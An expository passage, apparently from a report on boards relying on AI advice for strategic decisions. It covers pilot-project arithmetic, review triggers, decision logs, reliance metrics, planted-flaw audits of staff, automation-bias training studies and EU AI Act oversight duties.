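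Dividing a project into stages doesn't solve the problem either. *Stage-Gate Escalation* examines projects that had to pass a series of approvals at Sony Ericsson, the former phone maker. Early on, too little was certain for anyone to disprove a business case. Later, when people had better information, they concentrated on finishing and didn't update the case. When a case did get worse, it attracted more attention from the organisation, which seemed to make cancellation less likely.

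Klingebiel and Rammer (2021), in *Optionality and Selectiveness in Innovation*, found that firms that drop products during development tend to release money in steps, employ dedicated portfolio managers and reward people for abandoning projects efficiently. These firms also run more projects, so they can move money from a cancelled project to another. This is a correlation, and having many projects may by itself make it easier to cancel one.

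### A pilot in the market-entry case

Suppose that the firm can run a pilot in one city for 15 million before it decides whether to spend the 100 million. The pilot shows whether the venture would succeed. The delay lets competitors establish themselves, which reduces the gross return from 260 million to 200 million. If *p* is the chance of success, the expected results in millions are:

```
enter now:     p × 260 − 100
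pilot first:   p × (200 − 100) − 15

equal when     p = 85 / 160 ≈ 53%
```

If the chance of success is 70%, as the AI estimates, entering now is worth 82 million and the pilot 55 million. If the chance is 35%, entering now loses 9 million and the pilot gains 20 million. The pilot is better than entering now if the chance of success is below about 53%, and better than staying out if it is above 15%.

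The board therefore no longer has to settle whether the AI is right. If it runs the pilot and the 70% estimate was correct, it gives up 27 million compared with entering now. If it enters now and the 35% estimate was correct, it is 29 million worse off than with the pilot. A board that finds the two estimates equally believable should expect almost the same average result from either choice, but a failed pilot costs 15 million and a failed entry costs 100 million.

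#### When the pilot misleads

Real pilots make mistakes. Suppose that the pilot goes well for 90% of the ventures that would succeed and for 20% of those that would fail, and that the firm spends the 100 million only if the pilot goes well:

```
imperfect pilot:   p × 0.90 × 100 − (1 − p) × 0.20 × 100 − 15
```

The table includes 40%, which was the directors' average estimate at the end of their meeting.

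| Chance of success | Enter now | Perfect pilot | Imperfect pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | +82 million | +55 million | +42 million |
| 40% | +4 million | +25 million | +9 million |
| 35% | −9 million | +20 million | +3.5 million |

The imperfect pilot is the best choice only if the chance of success is between about 32% and 43%. If that chance is 35%, the pilot still carries a 13% risk of losing 115 million, but entering now carries a 65% risk of losing 100 million.

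A sponsor can easily make a pilot too encouraging by choosing the friendliest city and sending the two best managers. The competitor may also ignore a small newcomer and cut its prices only when the full launch begins. At a 40% chance that the venture succeeds, the pilot's expected value would fall from a gain of 9 million to a loss of 9 million if it went well for 50% of doomed ventures instead of 20%. Someone other than the sponsor should therefore choose the city and the staff.

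#### When the board ignores the result

All these figures assume the firm stops after a failed pilot. Suppose the pilot is perfect and the true chance of success is 35%, but the board sometimes goes ahead after a failure because it has already spent 15 million and announced its plans. Doing so after 31% of failed pilots would eliminate the pilot's expected gain of 20 million. Above about 45%, the firm would have done better to enter at once. Nearly half of the employees in the experiment by Barton and colleagues chose to continue, so these rates are plausible.

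### The parts of a revisable decision

#### Stages and review triggers

A stage is a part of the plan that the firm can pay for without committing itself to the rest. Reviews should come just before large payments, because stopping makes less sense once the money is spent. Suppose a plan costs 100 million and returns 200 million if it succeeds. Before the firm spends anything, going ahead needs at least a 50% chance of success (100/200). Once the firm has spent half, finishing costs another 50 million for the same return, so any chance above 25% is enough. A manager who wants to finish at that point may be reasoning correctly rather than escalating commitment, but a review before the first payment might have saved the whole 100 million.

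A review trigger is an observable event, fixed in advance, that forces the board to reconsider. Each trigger needs a date, a threshold and a consequence. The firm in the market-entry case could use these (the details are invented):

| Date | What the firm checks | Threshold | If it isn't met |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2026 | The competitor's orders from two suppliers for 2027 | No new orders | The pilot doesn't start |
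| 31 January 2027 | Qualified local managers under contract | Two | The pilot waits, for 60 days at most |
| 30 June 2027 | Pilot customers who order again | 40% | The firm closes the pilot |
| Any day | A change in the licence rules | Any change that affects the firm | New vote within 14 days |

The analyst or the finance department should set the thresholds, because rules that executives set for themselves helped them little in the experiment by Boulding and colleagues. Given Liang's result, the board should also treat 38% as a miss. The plan then stops unless the directors write down new estimates and vote to continue. A narrow miss can be bad luck, particularly in a small pilot, so the vote shouldn't be a formality. But the board shouldn't lower the threshold to 35% and call the result a pass.

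#### An owner who can stop the plan

One named person should be able to stop the plan without a vote, but continuing after a missed trigger should require a vote. That person shouldn't be the plan's sponsor. The two directors who voted against entry are also a poor choice, because they may be too eager to prove themselves right.

Stopping too soon is also an error. Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester, who ran experiments with innovation managers, distinguish persisting with a failing project from abandoning a promising one. A firm notices the first error more easily because it sees the losses. The owner should therefore keep following the market for a year after closing a pilot to learn whether another firm succeeds there.

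#### An exit budget

An exit budget is money the firm sets aside at the start to pay for stopping the project. Of the pilot's 15 million, 2 million might cover ending a lease, redundancy pay and the managers' return home. Without this budget, the owner would have to ask for more money for a failed project, and could delay the request by another quarter.

The public announcement needs the same care. The firm can say that it is running a pilot and will decide in July 2027, which would let it close the pilot then without breaking a promise.

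### The decision log

A decision log records what the board decided, what the AI advised and why the board agreed or disagreed, before anyone knows the result. Otherwise, people will reconstruct their reasons from memory after the pilot has gone well or badly. If the board chose the pilot, its entry might look like this:

| Line | Log entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | 12 October 2026: run the 15 million pilot; the 100 million is not approved |
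| AI's advice | Enter now, 70% chance of success |
| System | Exact model name and version; the prompt and all ten answers saved |
| Inputs | Competitor leaving (not yet confirmed), distributor's capacity, market growth, licence time; a dated copy of each source saved |
| Directors' estimates | 30% to 50%, average 40% |
| Objections | Two of the four experienced managers are about to retire; minority view attached |
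| Reasons | At 40%, a perfect pilot is worth 25 million and immediate entry 4 million |
| Owner | Finance director, who can stop the pilot alone |
| Valid until | 30 June 2027, or earlier if a review trigger is met |

The secretary can add dated notes but shouldn't change the original lines. A later reader could spot a weakness in the entry above, because the reason it gives uses the value of a perfect pilot. With an imperfect pilot, the advantage over immediate entry is only 5 million.

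The list of inputs makes later revision much quicker. If the regulator changes its rules in February, the analyst can search the log for every decision that relied on the old ones. A log can also fail if directors record only reasons that would look good to a lawyer. Keeping the entry to one page and copying the estimates from the directors' sheets make this harder, but don't prevent it.

### What the software can do

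Most AI tools treat an answer as finished once it appears on screen. A tool for strategic proposals could save each recommendation with the prompt, the model version and a copy of the documents as they were that day. A web link isn't enough, because the page's owner may rewrite it.

Each recommendation could also have an expiry date. After that date, the software would mark the advice as out of date and would not attach it to a new order or budget request until someone had reviewed it. If an input changed before then, the software would alert the owner and run the question again. It could also keep draft contracts and orders locked until the secretary had recorded the decision, and prepare a closing plan alongside them so that stopping would be as easy as going ahead.

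Associations Now's *Can AI Make Executive Decisions?* quotes the consultancy Deloitte's advice to build "override privileges, escalation paths, and consensus rules" into such systems. "Escalation" here means passing a decision up to someone senior, not escalation of commitment. These features are sensible, but there is no good evidence yet that they improve strategic decisions.

#### Reversals with no cause

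Asking the AI the same question again creates a problem, because its answer can change when nothing else has. Suppose the AI recommends entry in 60% of runs on identical inputs. A firm that asked once a month and always followed the latest answer would change course in 48% of months (2 × 0.6 × 0.4) for no reason. Staff and distributors would soon stop taking the firm's plans seriously.

The firm can avoid most of this by asking again only when an input changes or a review is due, and by running the question ten times instead of once. If it reconsidered only when at least eight of the ten answers opposed entry, the same AI would cause a false alarm about 1% of the time. The analyst should also run the old inputs through the current model. If the advice on those has changed too, the cause is probably a new version of the model rather than news about the market.

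Even a real change in the advice may not justify a change of plan. If switching costs 10 million in broken contracts and the new option is better by 6 million before that cost, the firm should keep its current plan. The 10 million is a future cost that the firm can still avoid, so counting it isn't a sunk-cost error.

### When commitment is worth more than flexibility

Some bold plans work only if the firm commits fully from the start. A distributor may refuse shelf space to a firm that might soon withdraw, and a payment network with users in only one city may be useless to people who travel. Grant could not easily have tested his march on Vicksburg with a small force, because a small force without supply lines could have been captured. In *Moving Beyond Stage-Gate Project Management*, Loch and Si (2023) make the related point that fixed approval stages work well for incremental improvements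 but less well for breakthroughs.

The pilot calculation can show when this objection is decisive. Suppose customers distrust a temporary entrant, so the pilot goes well for only 50% of the ventures that would succeed after a full launch, and still for 20% of those that would fail. Then, whatever the venture's chance of success, either entering now or staying out is better than running the pilot. But a sponsor who wants the whole 100 million has an incentive to claim that a pilot can't work. The board should ask for the specific obstacle, such as a distributor's written refusal to supply a pilot, and not accept a general statement that boldness requires commitment.

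A plan that can't be piloted may still have reversible parts. The firm could lease its warehouse, negotiate a break clause or sell a share of the venture to a partner. If it can do none of these, it should require a higher chance of success than the 38.5% at which immediate entry breaks even, because it will have no way to limit the damage from an error the directors missed.

A rival that knows what would make an organisation change course can also fake that signal. If a competitor learns that the firm will leave when fewer than 40% of pilot customers order again, it can offer those customers a discount until July to push the firm out. The organisation should therefore keep its thresholds private, even if it announces that a review will take place. It should also check whether a bad result came from customers' lack of interest or a rival's price cut. If the rival can't afford the cut for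 long, that is a reason to extend the pilot, but if it could sustain the cut for years, that is a good reason to leave.

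## Testing whether the safeguards work

A firm that adopts pre-commitment sheets, source checks, premortems and pilots may still not know whether its directors use AI advice better than before. Experiments give little reason to assume that they do. Among the papers Raees and Papangelis reviewed, seven reported that an intervention helped people rely on AI appropriately, five that it made their reliance less appropriate, and six that it had no clear effect.

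### Why acceptance and trust are poor measures

The easiest figure to collect is how often people accept the AI's advice, but it can hide large differences in judgement. Suppose that two groups of managers each disagree with an AI on 50 yes-or-no questions with known answers. The AI is right on 30 of these questions and the managers are right on the other 20 (the numbers are invented):

| | Group A | Group B |
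|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer when it was right | 24 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Kept their own answer when the AI was wrong | 8 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| Switched to the AI's answer overall | 36 of 50 | 36 of 50 |
| Right in the end | 32 of 50 | 38 of 50 |

Both groups accepted the AI's answer 72% of the time, but Group B got six more questions right.

Asking people how much they trust the AI is no better. Sun reports a correlation of 0.425 between people's trust ratings and how often they followed an AI's advice, so trust accounted for only about 18% of the variation. Even if the correlation were perfect, trust ratings would show only who follows the AI most often, without showing whether they follow it when it is right.

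### Two rates instead of one

Schemmer and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, introduced the two rates that tell these groups apart: relative AI reliance (switching to correct advice) and relative self-reliance (resisting wrong advice). For Group A:

```
relative AI reliance   = 24 / 30 = 80%
relative self-reliance =  8 / 20 = 40%
```

Small samples make these rates very uncertain. With only 20 cases, the 95% confidence interval for Group A's 40% runs from about 19% to 64%, so the group might resist wrong advice rarely or most of the time. Reducing the margin of error to ten percentage points would take about 90 cases. A board of seven that judges three flawed proposals produces 21 judgements at most, and these aren't independent because the directors all see the same proposals.

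Both rates leave out every case in which the person and the AI gave the same first answer. A manager who already agreed with the AI hasn't relied on it by keeping that answer, so counting such cases would overstate the AI's influence. But leaving them out means the rates can't detect errors that people and the AI share. For example, the War College students who left Taiwan out of their plan, as the AI did, would not have scored any worse for it.

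A firm needs both rates because a change to the software can improve one and worsen the other. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compared several ways of explaining an AI's predictions. Explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations that only listed the features behind a prediction, but lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation. A supplier could advertise the examples as a success by publishing only the rate that rose.

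Adding the rates together causes a similar problem. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations improved a combined score for appropriate reliance. With explanations, people followed correct advice more often (74.6% of the time, up from 69.9%) but overrode wrong advice slightly less often (37.7%, down from 40.0%), though the small fall could be chance. The explanations seem to have made people somewhat more willing to follow the AI, without making them better at telling when its advice was right.

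### Comparing results with the best possible use of the advice

The two rates don't show how well Group A could have done. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by comparing people's results with two reference points. The baseline is the result of always following the AI or always following one's own judgement, whichever is better. The benchmark is the expected result of an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information, knows how reliable the AI and the person are in each kind of case, and picks whichever answer is more likely to be right.

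Suppose that the AI had good sources for 30 of Group A's 50 questions and was right on 27 of them. It had thin sources for the other 20 and was right on only 3. A manager who knew this would follow the AI only where its sources were good:

| Way of using the advice | Expected right answers out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Always keep one's own answer | 20 |
| Always follow the AI (the baseline) | 30 |
| What Group A did | 32 |
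| Follow the AI 36 times, in the best cases for it | about 40 |
| Follow the AI only where its sources are good (the benchmark) | 44 |

The advice could have produced 14 more right answers than the baseline, and Group A gained 2 of them. The fourth row divides the other 12 into what Guo and colleagues call reliance loss and discrimination loss. Reliance loss is about 4 right answers, the number an ideal decision-maker would lose if they had to follow the AI as often as Group A did, 36 times instead of 30. Discrimination loss is the remaining 8 or so, which Group A lost by following the AI in the wrong cases.

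A firm can use this split to choose a remedy. Teaching Group A's members to look at the AI's sources would address the larger loss, while telling them to trust the AI less would address only the smaller one.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Gagan Bansal's team in which people answered questions from a law school entrance test with an AI's help. Bansal's team had suggested that explanations failed to help because people relied on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people followed the AI too often, but found that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the shortfall came from following it on the wrong questions.

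They also reanalysed an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better at this that always following its advice beat nearly everything the participants did. Even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little by also considering the participants' answers. A firm should therefore check whether its managers could have improved on the AI's advice before blaming them for not doing so.

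This method also accounts for how much each mistake costs. If the AI and a director are about equally likely to be right, it hardly matters if the board follows the one slightly less likely to be right. It matters a great deal if the board follows an AI that is almost certainly wrong about a 100 million investment. A simple count of errors gives both mistakes the same weight.

The drawback is that estimating the benchmark takes a lot of data. The firm has to estimate how often the AI and the staff are right in each kind of case, and if nearly every case is unique, the estimated benchmark can be much too high. A firm can realistically do this for routine forecasts, such as whether suppliers will deliver on time, but it will need a cruder method for strategic proposals.

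### An audit with planted flaws

A firm rarely knows whether a real proposal is sound, so to test whether its staff would notice a bad one, it has to write a flawed one itself. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* proposes such exercises to test whether people recognise mistakes in AI advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* recommends controlled studies with planted errors, and tracking whether people check what the AI tells them.

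#### Building the proposals

The analyst makes two versions of a real AI proposal. For the market-entry case, both could state that the leading competitor is leaving. In the sound version, two of the competitor's suppliers have confirmed that it has placed no orders for next year. In the flawed version, the only evidence is three news articles repeating the competitor's press release. Everything else is identical, including the length and the confident tone.

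Other flaws worth planting are a missing constraint, an out-of-date rule and a plan that needs more experienced managers than the firm has. Each flaw should be serious enough to change the decision, and staff must be able to find it with the documents and time they have. To test whether a flaw can be found, the analyst can give the flawed version to two colleagues from another department and tell them it contains a mistake. If neither finds it, the flaw is too well hidden for a fair test.

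The test needs the sound versions because a manager who rejects every proposal would otherwise get a perfect score. Some sound versions should be bold, so that staff don't learn to assume any surprising proposal is a test.

#### Telling staff

The firm should announce that tests will take place during the year, but not when. It should also say who will see individual results and promise not to use them in appraisals. Staff who learn that their employer secretly gave them false documents may stop trusting the software, the analyst or both.

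The announcement will probably make people read more carefully, so their scores may overstate their normal performance. But if tests can come at any time, some of that extra care may last all year, which is useful because a reliable AI can make its users careless. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) quotes a 2016 review that found people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied.

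The test must never affect a real decision. For managers, the analyst can slip it among ordinary drafts, as long as one person outside the team can stop it before anyone signs a contract or calls a distributor. Directors have legal duties and their minutes are official records, so a board should take the test in a separate exercise. A military staff should do the same and keep planted reports out of live operations.

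#### Scoring

Suppose that 40 managers take part. Each writes down a first view, reads the AI's advice and then decides. Half see the sound version and half see the flawed one (the results are invented):

| | Sound version | Flawed version |
|---|---|---|
| Approved entry | 14 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Rejected it and named the planted flaw | – | 5 of 20 |
| Rejected it for another reason | 6 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

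Without the sound version of the plan, the firm might count all eight of the twenty managers who rejected the bad plan as successes. But six of twenty also rejected the sound version, so some of the eight probably just dislike foreign markets. The five who named the flaw are better evidence of skill.

If 20% of bold proposals are sound, then by Bayes' rule these managers' approval raises the probability that a proposal is sound only to about 23%. If the firm introduces source checks and a later audit finds that managers still approve 70% of sound proposals but only 30% of flawed ones, approval raises that probability to 37%. This would be some evidence that the checks work, but one audit of this size isn't enough. The standard error of the ten-point gap between 70% and 60% is about 15 points, so the firm should combine the results of several audits before it draws conclusions.

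Planted flaws may also be easier to find than real ones, because the analyst can plant only the kinds of mistake the firm already knows about. A good score is therefore weaker evidence than a bad one. If managers miss a flaw that colleagues found in twenty minutes, they will probably miss subtler ones too.

#### Debriefing

The analyst should reveal the flaw within a day or two, while participants still remember what they were thinking. Each participant sees both versions and learns which check would have exposed the difference. In the experiment by Shaw and Nave, people with money at stake and immediate feedback rejected wrong advice about twice as often. The debriefing gives managers feedback that they don't get from real strategic decisions.

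It also helps to ask who noticed something odd and said nothing. If three managers doubted the press release and kept quiet, the firm has a problem with dissent, and more training in checking sources won't solve it.

Afterwards, the analyst has to delete the false documents from every shared folder and from the AI's stored memory. Otherwise, the AI may cite them in a later proposal.

Audits can also lead staff to reject good advice if they see one planted failure after another. Raees and Papangelis list a poor impression of the AI among the factors that made reliance worse. Staff may also dismiss a real warning as a drill. The debriefing should therefore cover both the flawed proposals people accepted and the sound ones they rejected, and anyone who suspects a test should be able to ask the person who can stop it.

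### What to score when results take years

An audit measures how people handle proposals made up for the test, but the firm also wants to know how they handle real ones. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* suggests judging reliance by outcomes, measured days or weeks later if necessary, and defines people as over-reliant if they relied on the AI and did not achieve what they wanted. However, a market entry may take six years to succeed or fail.

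That definition is risky for a single strategic decision. If a board had good reasons to approve a venture with a true 70% chance of success, it would still count as over-reliant in the 30% of cases where the venture failed. A board that approved a terrible plan and got lucky would look wise. Outcomes are a fair test only across enough decisions for luck to average out.

The same paper makes a more useful point about what people rely on. An LLM may argue for both options, or a director may accept its argument and reject its recommendation, so "accepted" and "rejected" don't cover every case. It is better to score the individual claims and the work the board did on them. The secretary can take most of this from the decision log:

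| What to score | How to count it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive assumptions | Share confirmed outside the AI system before the vote | The board votes while the main one is still unconfirmed |
| Objections | Share that received an answer with facts someone can check | The same objection returns in the next three proposals |
| Changed estimates | Share of revisions with a specific reason | Every revision moves towards the AI's figure |
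| Review triggers | Share of missed thresholds that led to a stop or a new vote | The board lowers the threshold afterwards |
| Short-term forecasts | Accuracy before and after seeing the AI's advice | The advice makes the directors less accurate |

Forecasts are the best of these measures because they can be checked against what happened. The Brier score, a common way to grade a probability forecast, is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If a director gives a distributor a 40% chance of signing by June, the AI says 70%, and the distributor doesn't sign by then, the director scores 0.16 and the AI scores 0.49.

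The directors can record each forecast twice, once before and once after they see the AI's. After 50 forecasts, the average scores might look like this (again invented):

| Forecast | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Directors, before seeing the AI's forecast | 0.24 |
| AI alone | 0.21 |
| Directors, after seeing the AI's forecast | 0.22 |
| Best fixed weighting of the directors' first forecasts and the AI's | 0.19 |

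The advice helped the directors, but they would have done slightly better by copying the AI and better still by averaging consistently. This comparison applies Guo and colleagues' idea to a record that a firm can collect. The result in the last row is somewhat too good, because the analyst can find the best weighting only after the results are in. It would be fairer to choose the weighting using the first 25 forecasts and test it on the other 25.

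Welzel and Vincent built an editor that shows writers, as they work, how closely their text matches the AI's. Only four people tried it, but it seemed to make them more aware of what they had borrowed. A firm could apply the same measures to directors' written reasons to find sheets that mostly repeat the AI. Similar wording doesn't prove a fault, since the director may have checked the argument and agreed with it.

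Scores for following procedure are easy to inflate. If a board knows that the secretary counts objections, it can record ten trivial ones and answer them all. To check for this, someone from outside the firm could read a few log entries in full each year and judge whether the objections mattered.

### What training and experience do

Many organisations respond to over-reliance on AI by teaching people about it. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) is the largest study of whether such knowledge helps. It reports a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They then received a suggestion described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The suggestion was right or wrong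 at random.

Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's AI background from quiz questions, exposure to news and conversation about AI, and experience with programming and AI products. People with the least background changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. They interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. If they are right, a one-hour introduction to AI could make some managers rely more on AI advice.

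The study doesn't show this directly, because it measured how often people switched, including when the AI was right and they were wrong. Participants had got only 53% of the practice questions right, barely better than guessing, so taking advice was often sensible. Nobody received any training, and people who know a lot about AI differ from others in many ways. Only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly, so the study included very few real experts.

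Kahn and colleagues later gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. When the AI was wrong on the easier questions, the cadets switched to its answer about 8% of the time and the civilians about 18%, after adjusting for differences such as sex, AI background and practice scores.

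The cadets had studied warfare and AI, which Kahn and colleagues think may explain the gap. But the researchers didn't randomly assign anyone to training. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% of the practice questions right compared with 52% for the civilians, and the adjustment may not remove this advantage completely. The cadets took the survey in 2025, three years after the civilians, and volunteered in return for a little course credit.

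Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing, while the civilians hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Trusting a well-tested adviser more is sensible in real life, but it couldn't have helped in the experiment, where both advisers were wrong equally often.

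They also report that cadets and civilians rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44.4% and 45.1% of trials, and conclude that whatever protected the cadets from wrong advice didn't make them more open to correct advice. These figures probably overstate rejection. The cadets answered five easier questions each and got AI advice on about four-ninths of them, or about 524 trials. The reported total is close to that, at 516, so it seems to include people who already agreed with the AI and had nothing to change. Relative AI reliance would exclude those people.

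The evidence therefore gives a firm some reason to try training, but the firm shouldn't assume that it works. It can test this by training a randomly chosen half of its managers first and auditing both halves before it trains the rest. It would need about 97 independent cases in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in relative self-reliance from 40% to 60%. A single board will never collect that many, but a large company could in a year.

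### What official guidance and the law require

Two military disasters show why guidance has to address both too much and too little trust in automated systems. In 2003, according to Horowitz and Kahn, failures in the automated tracking and identification systems of American Patriot missiles contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Established practice was to leave the systems on their automatic settings. In 1988 the crew of the warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues say that the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

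Lauren Kahn, Emelia Probasco and Ronnie Kinoshita discussed such cases in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), a report for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They recommend that organisations set qualification standards for users, keep system designs consistent across upgrades, and regularly review whether their policies suit what the technology can do. A firm could use an audit as its qualification test, requiring managers to find a planted flaw before they handle real proposals.

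The US Army puts much of its effort into education. West Point says all cadets learn to work with AI in ways that improve their ability to "solve problems, and think critically". International texts also focus on training. The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, urges states to train personnel to understand the limits of AI systems and reduce automation bias. A draft from a United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons goes further and asks for measures to "detect, correct or mitigate" the bias. Detecting it requires some kind of test, but the passage doesn't specify one.

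The European Union's AI Act, which covers civilian uses, mentions automation bias by name in Article 14. Companies that supply high-risk AI systems must design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, override it and stop the system. The design must also enable overseers to stay aware that they may rely too much on the output, particularly if the system makes recommendations for human decisions. Organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

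High-risk systems under the EU AI Act include those used in recruitment, credit scoring, education and policing, as well as AI in some products already covered by EU safety law. An AI that advises a board on entering a market is not classed as high-risk, but one that screens applicants for management jobs in that market usually would be. The Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

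These duties were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as recruitment. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law has postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

Article 14 sets no limit on how often people may follow wrong advice and doesn't require anyone to measure how often they do. A supplier might try to comply by adding an on-screen warning and a page in the manual, but a manager can be aware of automation bias and still approve a flawed proposal. A buyer who wants better evidence can ask the supplier for both of Schemmer's rates, the number of cases behind each, and whether the people tested did similar work to the buyer's staff.
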